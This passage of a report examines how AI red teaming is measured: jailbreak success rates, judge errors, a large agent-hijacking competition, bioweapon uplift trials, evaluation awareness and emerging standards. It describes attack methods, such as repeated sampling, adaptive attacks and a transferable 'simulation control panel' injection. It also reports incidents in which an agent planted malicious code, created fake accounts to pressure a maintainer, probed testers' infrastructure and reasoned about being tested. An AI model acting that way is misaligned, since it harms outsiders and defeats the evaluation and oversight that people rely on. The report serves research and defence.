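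The second team needs the same target, and a model's name isn't enough to identify it because hosting companies can configure the same model differently. Replies can vary even when the tester sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. In its *Best Practice* document (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) therefore tells evaluators to record the model version, the host, the settings and whether the safeguards were on, and to keep every prompt and reply.

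### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft give two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must describe things worth comparing, and the tests must measure those things accurately. A medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it had.

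Their main example of this mistake is a study by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Meta's Llama 2. Huang and colleagues' own method, which varied the settings that control randomness, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests. The other method, which uses gradients to compute a string of odd characters, succeeded on 31%. But Huang and colleagues generated 392 replies to each request with their own method (eight under each of 49 settings) and judged the most promising one, while they generated only one reply per request with the other method.

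If a request succeeds on 1% of single tries, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies to each request under each setting. The single-try success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. To see how this can happen, suppose two of ten requests always succeed and the other eight never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one try or 49. If each request instead succeeds one time in five, the single-try rate is still 20%, but each is almost certain to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

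Repeating a request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent a smaller version of Llama 2 a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who claims that a new jailbreak is powerful should first show that it beats repeating the same request 50 times.

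The choice of requests also affects the attack success rate. Those 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, clearly not violate it in two, and be borderline in the other seven. A model that answers all ten will have a high attack success rate in that category, even though only one of its answers clearly violates the policy.

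### Errors by the judge

Two teams could agree on the target, the requests and the number of tries and still get different rates because of the judge. Let α be the true success rate. If the judge recognises a share TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly counts a share FPR of the failures as successes (the false positive rate), then on average:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

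Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. The judge in their example is right 80% of the time on both models. (The true and false positive rates in the table follow from the other figures.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes that the judge recognises | 76% | 90% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
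| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Measured success rate | 46% | 60% |

Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful but rarely made this error with other models. Judges' errors can also vary by jailbreak method. For example, a string of odd characters may cause a model to write nonsense, which some judges count as a successful jailbreak.

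False positives matter most when successful attacks are rare. Suppose an attack really works on 0.5% of attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of the successes but also miscounts 2% of the failures. The measured rate will be about 2.4%, nearly five times the true one. The team can correct for this by rearranging the formula:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

The correction works only if the team knows the judge's error rates precisely. If the false positive rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 2.5%, the corrected success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1.1%. A developer couldn't use this judge to prove that its rate was below 1%, no matter how many attacks it ran.

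Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each jailbreak method. To measure that accuracy, people must check a sample of the judge's decisions, but people also disagree with one another, as Anthropic found when people rated its crowdworkers' attacks.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack that rarely succeeds on a single try can still be likely to succeed when repeated. If an attack succeeds on average once in 1,000 tries and the tries are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of at least one success, or about 63%.

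A test that finds no successful attacks also needs careful interpretation. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, by the earlier arithmetic. A developer could truthfully publish that bound, but if the true rate were 1%, an attacker who also made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations assume that every try has the same chance of success and that the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries. For example, someone guessing at random on a padlock with three ten-digit dials has one chance in 1,000 on each try, and so a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 tries. But an attacker who can feel a click when a dial is in the right position needs at most 30 tries. A tester who made 300 random guesses without opening the lock would learn almost nothing about how well it resists that attacker.

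People who attack models can often learn from a failed attempt. A partial answer or the wording of a refusal may show which part of the request caused the failure, and the attacker can change that part. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also reuse or publish it, and its chance of success is then far higher than one in 1,000. The 63% and 1% figures therefore reflect the attacks the testers happened to use as much as the model itself.

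### Attacks designed for the target

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, demonstrated this in January 2025 with an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), the upgraded model resisted previously tested hijacking attacks much better than the earlier version. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, and the success rate "increased dramatically". The success rates usually quoted are 11% for the baseline attack and 81% for the new ones.

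CAISI published the code for its version of AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing hijacking, as *agentdojo inspect*, so other teams can run tests in the same setting. But a team that repeated the old attacks would have got a low attack success rate again and overestimated the model's safety.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which Srivastava and colleagues cited, found the same problem in 12 published defences against jailbreaks and hijacking. Adapted attacks usually succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the defences try to keep an agent on its task by marking the trusted text or repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

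Nasr and colleagues tested defences with three kinds of automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. The humans broke every defence they faced in the comparison. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't simply fooled the judge. They consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable.

Their results show that the original tests were too weak but don't rank the defences, because each one faced different tasks and attacks. They deliberately gave the attacker a large computing budget because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much computing it took to break it. A developer assessing the risk from a fraudster with a laptop would also need to know how much computing an attack takes.

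### A competition with 13 models

A public competition lets many people adapt their attacks to the same set of models. Gray Swan, a company that runs such competitions, organised one on agent hijacking with support from UK AISI and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* confirms that attackers hijacked every model at least once.

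In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent email. The participant controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox and has to get the agent to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of the summary. In most of the 41 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it concealed the attack. The reply had to score above 7 on every criterion. The organisers based this threshold on earlier competitions and didn't test it on this one.

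To make the comparison fair, the organisers gave the models false names, different for each participant, so that nobody could target a particular company, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. The results still depend heavily on what one counts. The table compares the models with the lowest and highest overall rates, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
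|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded and passed the concealment test | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Attempts in which the agent took the harmful action, concealed or not | About 2% | About 16% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 | 37 of 37 |
| Attacks from the whole competition that worked when rerun on this model | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini does worse on every measure, by a factor that ranges from about three to 18. The 2% is an estimate from the other published rates, and the scenario counts exclude four that the organisers used in a trial round. The second row is probably the most useful for a buyer concerned about stolen data, because the data is stolen whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards.

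The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, read the agent's response, and submit the attempt for judging only if it looked promising. The 8,648 successes are about 3% of all attempts but 13% of the 67,634 submitted. The published rates use all attempts, so a successful attack that a participant didn't submit counts as a failure.

Test conditions also differed between models. Three models couldn't process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, where Gemini did worst. The organisers switched off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini and two others. This probably doesn't explain Gemini's high rate, since Kimi K2, the one model they later tested both ways, was slightly harder to hijack with reasoning on.

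Dziemian and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for the success rate in scenarios where the agent used tools other than a screen or a code repository. An interval this narrow makes sense only if the attempts were nearly independent. They weren't, because participants refined their own prompts and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A repeat of the competition with 464 different people could easily produce a rate well outside that range.

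Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted message, because participants could see the whole conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates are averages across all participants, and a better attacker could exceed them. Successes against each model also kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

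### Which attacks transferred

After the competition, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had succeeded against a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the most vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5.

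Some attacks also worked across different tasks with only a few words changed. The largest such group contained 63 nearly identical attacks, which told the agent that it was in a simulation with a control panel. Together, they succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues suspect a weakness in how developers train models to follow instructions, and recommend limiting what an agent can do with untrusted text instead of relying on training alone.

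These results suggest that the developer of the email agent in the example model could start with an easy test, running attacks that had beaten the most resistant models. A high success rate would show that the agent wasn't ready for release. A low rate would be much weaker evidence of safety, as CAISI's experience with Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed.

Many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had originally beaten. Even on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more consistent, repeated attacks succeeded only somewhere above 50% of the time. Selection partly explains this. An attack that works one time in ten enters the collection if its author happens to submit the attempt that worked, but it will probably fail on the next try. Following OWASP's rule to report how often testers could reproduce each finding would expose such attacks.

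The organisers published their testing software but only 95 of the attacks. All 95 were against Qwen, and none worked on the models whose weights are secret. The organisers offer to run the full set for others on request. Withholding the rest keeps effective attacks away from criminals and makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but an independent team has to rely on the organisers to reproduce the main results. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were in the competition, co-wrote the paper, so independent checks would be valuable.

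All of the rates are for models from 2025, so they are of little help in deciding which model to buy now. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the competition between late 2025 and August 2026. The organisers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round, which keeps the test relevant but makes it hard to tell whether agents are improving. Keeping a few old models in each round would help, because a change in their rates would show how much harder or easier the new scenarios were.

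### What NIST's proof rules out

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, had released it in draft as *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), and the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026. If the result holds, a standard can't certify a model as permanently safe from jailbreaks.

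The proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. Vassilev first assumes a model that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. Its policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt produces a longer forbidden prompt. A "checker", which stands for all the guardrails together, confirms a statement only if the statement is true and has a proof that the checker can verify. The argument then has four steps:

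1. Choose a large number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, the statement must be true for infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first *x* for which the checker confirms the statement.
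4. This program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store the number *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, so for a large enough *n* it is shorter than *n* bits. If it ever output a prompt, the statement about that prompt would be false. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any prompt, even though it is true for infinitely many.

This shows that the checker can't establish certain facts about the length of the shortest program that prints a forbidden prompt. A filter can block a request for bomb-making instructions without knowing that length. The third step even assumes that a program can list the forbidden prompts, and therefore recognise them. A filter that blocked every prompt would also stop every jailbreak, though it would make the model useless. NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get through therefore needs a further argument.

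Vassilev argues informally that human language is so ambiguous that attackers will always find new ways to disguise what they want. This is plausible, and the competition and the 12 broken defences support it better than the theorem does.

Vassilev also gives a version of the argument for real models, which limit prompt length. A complete list of forbidden prompts would then be finite, but far too long for anyone to write or test. This version assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts, which is certainly true. But one rule can cover an enormous number of prompts, so having fewer rules than prompts doesn't by itself prove that there is a gap.

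Even on NIST's reading, the proof rules out only a permanent pass. It includes no estimate of how hard it is to find a working prompt and no method for finding one. A standard can still require a finite test that supports a limited claim. Testing laboratories rate safes this way, by how many minutes a safe withstands a skilled person with specified tools, and people understand that the rating doesn't mean the safe is impossible to open.

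In line with this approach, Vassilev recommends constant red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans for limiting the damage and recovering quickly when an attack succeeds. According to NIST, the aim is to make new attacks take more resources than attackers have. A standard based on that aim would measure effort as well as success rates. For the example model's email agent, it might require five testers with stated experience to spend 200 hours each on 20 scenarios. The developer would report how many scenarios they broke, how long the first success took in each, and how often the attack worked when repeated. The result would apply only until the developer changed the agent.

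### How far the official guidance helps

NIST and NAAIMES have written guidance on measuring models, but neither wrote it for red teams. CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced the draft, says the draft covers automated benchmarks and that CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. NAAIMES's July document builds on the draft but leaves out red teaming, agents and the interpretation of results.

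Much of the advice would still improve a red-team report. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark measured. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators check automated judges against human decisions on a representative sample, and state whether a result is an average or the best of several tries. Following that last recommendation would have exposed the problem with the 89% and 31% figures for Llama 2.

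In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers object that the draft treats the number of tries mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task in their own research. Two agents that both fail 30% of the time may need very different repairs if one always fails on the same tasks and the other fails unpredictably. The researchers also want reports to include the worst outcomes and the severity of failures, which would help in assessing rare but catastrophic attacks.

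A related publication, NIST AI 800-3, applies a more advanced statistical method, the generalised linear mixed model, to the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks. This method can account for related results, such as many attempts by the same person, so it might give the hijacking competition's results a more realistic margin of error. However, the three benchmarks test knowledge and reasoning and involve no attacker.

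NAAIMES's advice on adjusting prompts would be wrong for a red team. It tells evaluators who adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model to do so on one set of questions and report results on another set they haven't looked at, typically 20% to 30% of the total. It considers failing to do this one of the most common and serious mistakes. But a criminal who wants a particular poison will keep adjusting the prompt until the model produces instructions for it. Testing only on unseen requests would usefully measure how well an attack generalises, but would underestimate what a determined attacker can do. A red-teaming standard would need to require results both on the requests used to adjust the attack and on unseen ones.

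The guidance also leaves open how much a red team should publish. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a proposal from Canada's AI safety institute that evaluators be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold details such as working jailbreaks. Another team could then repeat the method but not the exact attacks, unless the first team shared them privately. UK AISI says the network will pay particular attention to agents next.

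## Tests of dangerous capability and autonomous action, 2023–2026

A low attack success rate suggests that a model's safeguards work, but it doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do after getting past them. Under the older manuals and rules, testers find out whether someone can harm the system or organisation under test. Bank testers, for instance, imitate a thief who wants the bank's own money. The developer of the example model has a harder job, because it also has to find out how much the model would help a subscriber harm other people, and what its agent might do without being told to.

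Governments and developers now test AI models for dangerous capabilities and autonomous action. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists help with biology and chemistry, cyber security and autonomous behaviour among the subjects of two years of government-led testing.

### Measuring how much a model helps

OpenAI's expert testing of GPT-4 showed what the model could do, but not how much it added to what a chemist could find with a search engine. To measure this added help, often called uplift, researchers need a control group without the model, as in RAND's study of biological attacks. The nearest established method is the controlled trial, which medical researchers use to test drugs. If a share *p*₁ of people succeed with the model and a share *p*₀ succeed without it, the risk ratio is *p*₁/*p*₀. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference to the success rate, and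 2 means it doubled the rate.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested practical work, whereas RAND's teams only wrote plans. The study had 153 participants with little laboratory experience and ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

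Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and received safety training but no scientific instruction. They attempted five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus they used was harmless. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. After the laboratory work ended, the researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus, but they hadn't yet learned who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new standard to favour one side.

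Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The main result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual formula, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

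Some other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, against 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that combined the tasks estimated that access to AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, and it therefore deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance. Together, the results make a small benefit more likely than none, and a very large one unlikely, for these novices using these models.

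A determined attacker might get more out of the same models than the participants did. Two-fifths of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the trial left out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

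The bigger limitation is the choice of models tested. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended, and developers have since released much more capable models. Anthropic's releases in September and November 2026 were about two months apart, so an eight-week trial that began with one model would finish around the time its successor came out. Requiring a new trial before every release would be impractical. A standard could instead require occasional large trials, with quicker tests in between to check whether a new model has overcome the difficulties that held earlier participants back, such as models often giving them wrong DNA sequences.

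### From evidence to a threshold

A developer still has to decide what to do about the risk, even when the evidence is uncertain. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the second, CB-2, if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Hong's trial is relevant to CB-1 but has little relevance to CB-2, because none of its participants was an expert.

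In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

Part of the evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November, came from an exercise in which people used the model on one of two scenarios, about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare-earth metals. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But 27 of the 32 participants said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without the model, and the graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for an earlier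 model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days.

The model apparently saved a great deal of time, but the finished work was poor, partly because the model overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. Graders estimated the time saved, and participants guessed how they would have done without the model. A control group attempting the same scenarios would have given firmer evidence.

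Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what score would have changed it, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026), an outside assessment of the Mythos 5.1 decision, also accepts Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence. It notes that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. It also estimates that in one automated test, the people the model was compared with had two to ten times its resources, and a model that runs out of computing budget may look less dangerous than it is.

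Mowshowitz's question about the score seems the most important one for a standard. ISO/IEC require that an outsider can verify every requirement, and "functionally replacing" an expert isn't verifiable until someone specifies which tasks count and how well the model must do them. Anthropic could specify both before each test, as Hong and colleagues did with their main outcome. Anthropic currently sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and interprets the results. It can also change the rules, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes.

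Anthropic now puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a third party's summary of an Anthropic system card from April 2026. The company's models had reached the top of many of the available tests. This is a reasonable argument against relying too much on a fixed score, because a cut-off is useless on a test that every new model passes. But an overall assessment is even harder for an outsider to check, which makes independent review more important.

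The decision affects who gets which safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anybody can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos. The developer of the example model could do the same, but it would also have to test the application process, since a criminal might pose as a biologist.

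### Outside testers need the developer's permission

Organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities mostly depend on an invitation, as in the US government's voluntary hacking tests, whereas a bank supervisor can order a test. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic bypassed the British testers for the first time with this model.

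Invited testers work on terms the developer has agreed to. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, tested how much AI research Mythos 5.2 could do and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR worked without payment, mainly through ordinary API access and with some information from Anthropic. It drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text.

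In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could veto or redact their review. They report that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. Such disclosures are useful, and a standard could easily require them. But readers do not see reviews that a developer has vetoed, so published reviews may give too favourable a picture.

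### A subject that may recognise the test

To test what an agent does without being told to, testers give it an ordinary task, put an opportunity to misbehave within its reach, and watch. This differs from exercises in which testers imitate an attacker. For the example model, they might put a password in one of the messages in a mailbox, then ask the agent to tidy the mailbox. The result is informative only if the agent would behave the same way in a real mailbox.

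Earlier standards don't provide for a target that can tell it is being tested. A server responds to a tester's commands as it would to an attacker's. People testing a bank's security can hide the test from its defenders by telling almost nobody, but a model reads the whole test scenario, and an artificial detail may be enough to reveal the test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation.

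A model that considers whether it is being tested may not behave differently as a result, but if it does, the measurement error could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of the test cases, the testers will measure a rate of 0.4%. In real use, where it has less reason for suspicion, the rate could be close to 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would make the testers more confident in the 0.4% figure without correcting the error.

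Anthropic has examined models' internal activity as well as their words to try to find out how often suspicion of being tested affects their choices. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge concluded that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company doesn't estimate how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't correct the other results for test awareness.

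It isn't obvious how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of a hacking test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. In this case, the belief seems to have made harmful behaviour easier to justify. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

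Even specialists can't always tell whether a model behaved well because its training improved or because it recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which of these explains why newer models did better.

One response is to rely less on staged tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and adversarial audits. Monitoring covers situations that nobody has staged, but it finds a problem only after the agent has begun to act. Monitoring may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

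### Tests that affect outsiders

Penetration testers normally stay within the rules of engagement they sign, but an AI agent may act outside the limits of its test. In July 2026 UK AISI discovered that this had happened in its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the agent, Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations.

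In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted and concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

In another hacking test, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the testers' own infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

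UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. By October it had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and was able to resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. Removing it makes a test safer but less realistic, and probably easier for the model to recognise.

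### Existing incident guidance, adapted for agents

The key practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are a good example of how to extend an existing standard. They build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary catalogue of what an organisation's security should achieve, and on SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to security incidents. Many of the new items include the code of the matching entry in the framework. For instance, the advice to limit an agent's access to what its task requires refers to PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions.

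The ten practices follow the stages of ordinary incident management: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. The main change is in what counts as an incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a conventional one. The harm need not involve computer security. For example, an agent might make an unauthorised payment, contact outsiders or move physical equipment. The agencies also define a near-miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable risk of one.

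| Familiar security practice | What the agencies add for agents |
|---|---|
| Agree the scope with human testers | Put the scope, limits and rules of engagement in the agent's instructions |
| Separate parts of a network | Limit communication between agents, so that they can't coordinate without permission |
| Block unneeded connections | Look for ways an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored |
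| Repair known weaknesses | Assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses |
| Test the defences | Red-team the controls on agents before using them, with people and AI systems |
| Restore service after an incident | Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work |

The agencies say organisations should use AI systems as attackers in red teaming only where an AI that strays from its task couldn't harm critical systems. The older manuals didn't need such a rule, because a human tester who exceeds the scope can be held responsible.

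Several of these practices would have helped in the UK AISI incident. A strict list of permitted websites would probably have kept the agent away from the software project, and a way to stop it quickly would have limited the remaining runs. The agencies also want organisations to give affected outsiders a way to report incidents, which the maintainer could have used.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims exposed. The agencies advise organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. But all ten practices are voluntary, so a maintainer whose project an agent has attacked can't use them to demand an explanation.

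NIST hasn't yet made the same changes to its permanent guidance. It held a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, and its November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists an update of SP 800-61 as future work. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but UK AISI doesn't intend to make them compulsory.

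## Formal standards and legal duties, 2025–2026

Most of the AI guidance described so far is voluntary, and much of it is too vague for an outsider to check whether a developer followed it. Formal standards and laws could be stricter. They can prescribe a testing method, set a result that the model has to reach, or only require that the model be tested. A requirement to test that specifies no method or result is the easiest to write and to satisfy badly, since an afternoon of typing prompts would meet it.

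### The planned specification for AI red teaming

On 15 April 2025, ISO and IEC registered a project for a technical specification on AI red teaming, TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*). Its published scope covers terminology, risks and attack vectors, planning and running exercises, reporting findings, and fitting red teaming into a system's life cycle. The specification applies to all types of AI system.

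ETRI, a South Korean research institute, proposed the specification and is its editor, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. It hopes to catch problems such as generative AI giving incorrect information, which can happen without an attacker, so it seems to use "red teaming" in the broad sense.

The specification is still some way from publication. In late August 2026, the German standards body, DIN, listed the ISO/IEC project as an approved work item, the same early status it had in 2025. National members voted on the final draft of Part 2 of the series from 9 June to 4 August 2025, and ISO/IEC published that part in early November. If a vote on Part 7 began on 1 September 2026, the same pace would lead to publication in late January 2027.

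ISO/IEC describe Part 7 as "guidance" but Parts 2 and 8 as "requirements and guidance". If the drafters keep to this and write "should" throughout, developers will have no requirements to meet, and claiming conformity will mean very little. The drafters could still add requirements before the final vote.

The published scope also leaves open whether a red team should look for new flaws or measure how often a model fails. A team should change its attacks as it learns if it is looking for new flaws, but to measure a failure rate it has to keep the attacks the same, or at least the attackers' time and tools, so that another team can repeat the work. The scope doesn't mention success rates, repeated attempts or judges.

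It is also unclear how far Part 7 will apply to a model on its own. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) defines an AI model as a "machine-readable representation of knowledge" and an AI system as an engineered system that generates outputs for a given set of human-defined objectives. The example developer's email agent is clearly a system, but its base model has no particular objectives until somebody builds a product with it. A specification written for systems may therefore miss the tests that only the developer can run.

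### Red teaming within ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2

ISO/IEC want Part 7's methods to align "as appropriate" with ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, a series of general software testing standards. The second standard, 29119-2, describes the testing process at three levels: the organisation, the management of a test, and the running of the software. The table applies this process to a red-team exercise on the example model's email agent.

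| Process in 29119-2 | What testers and managers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
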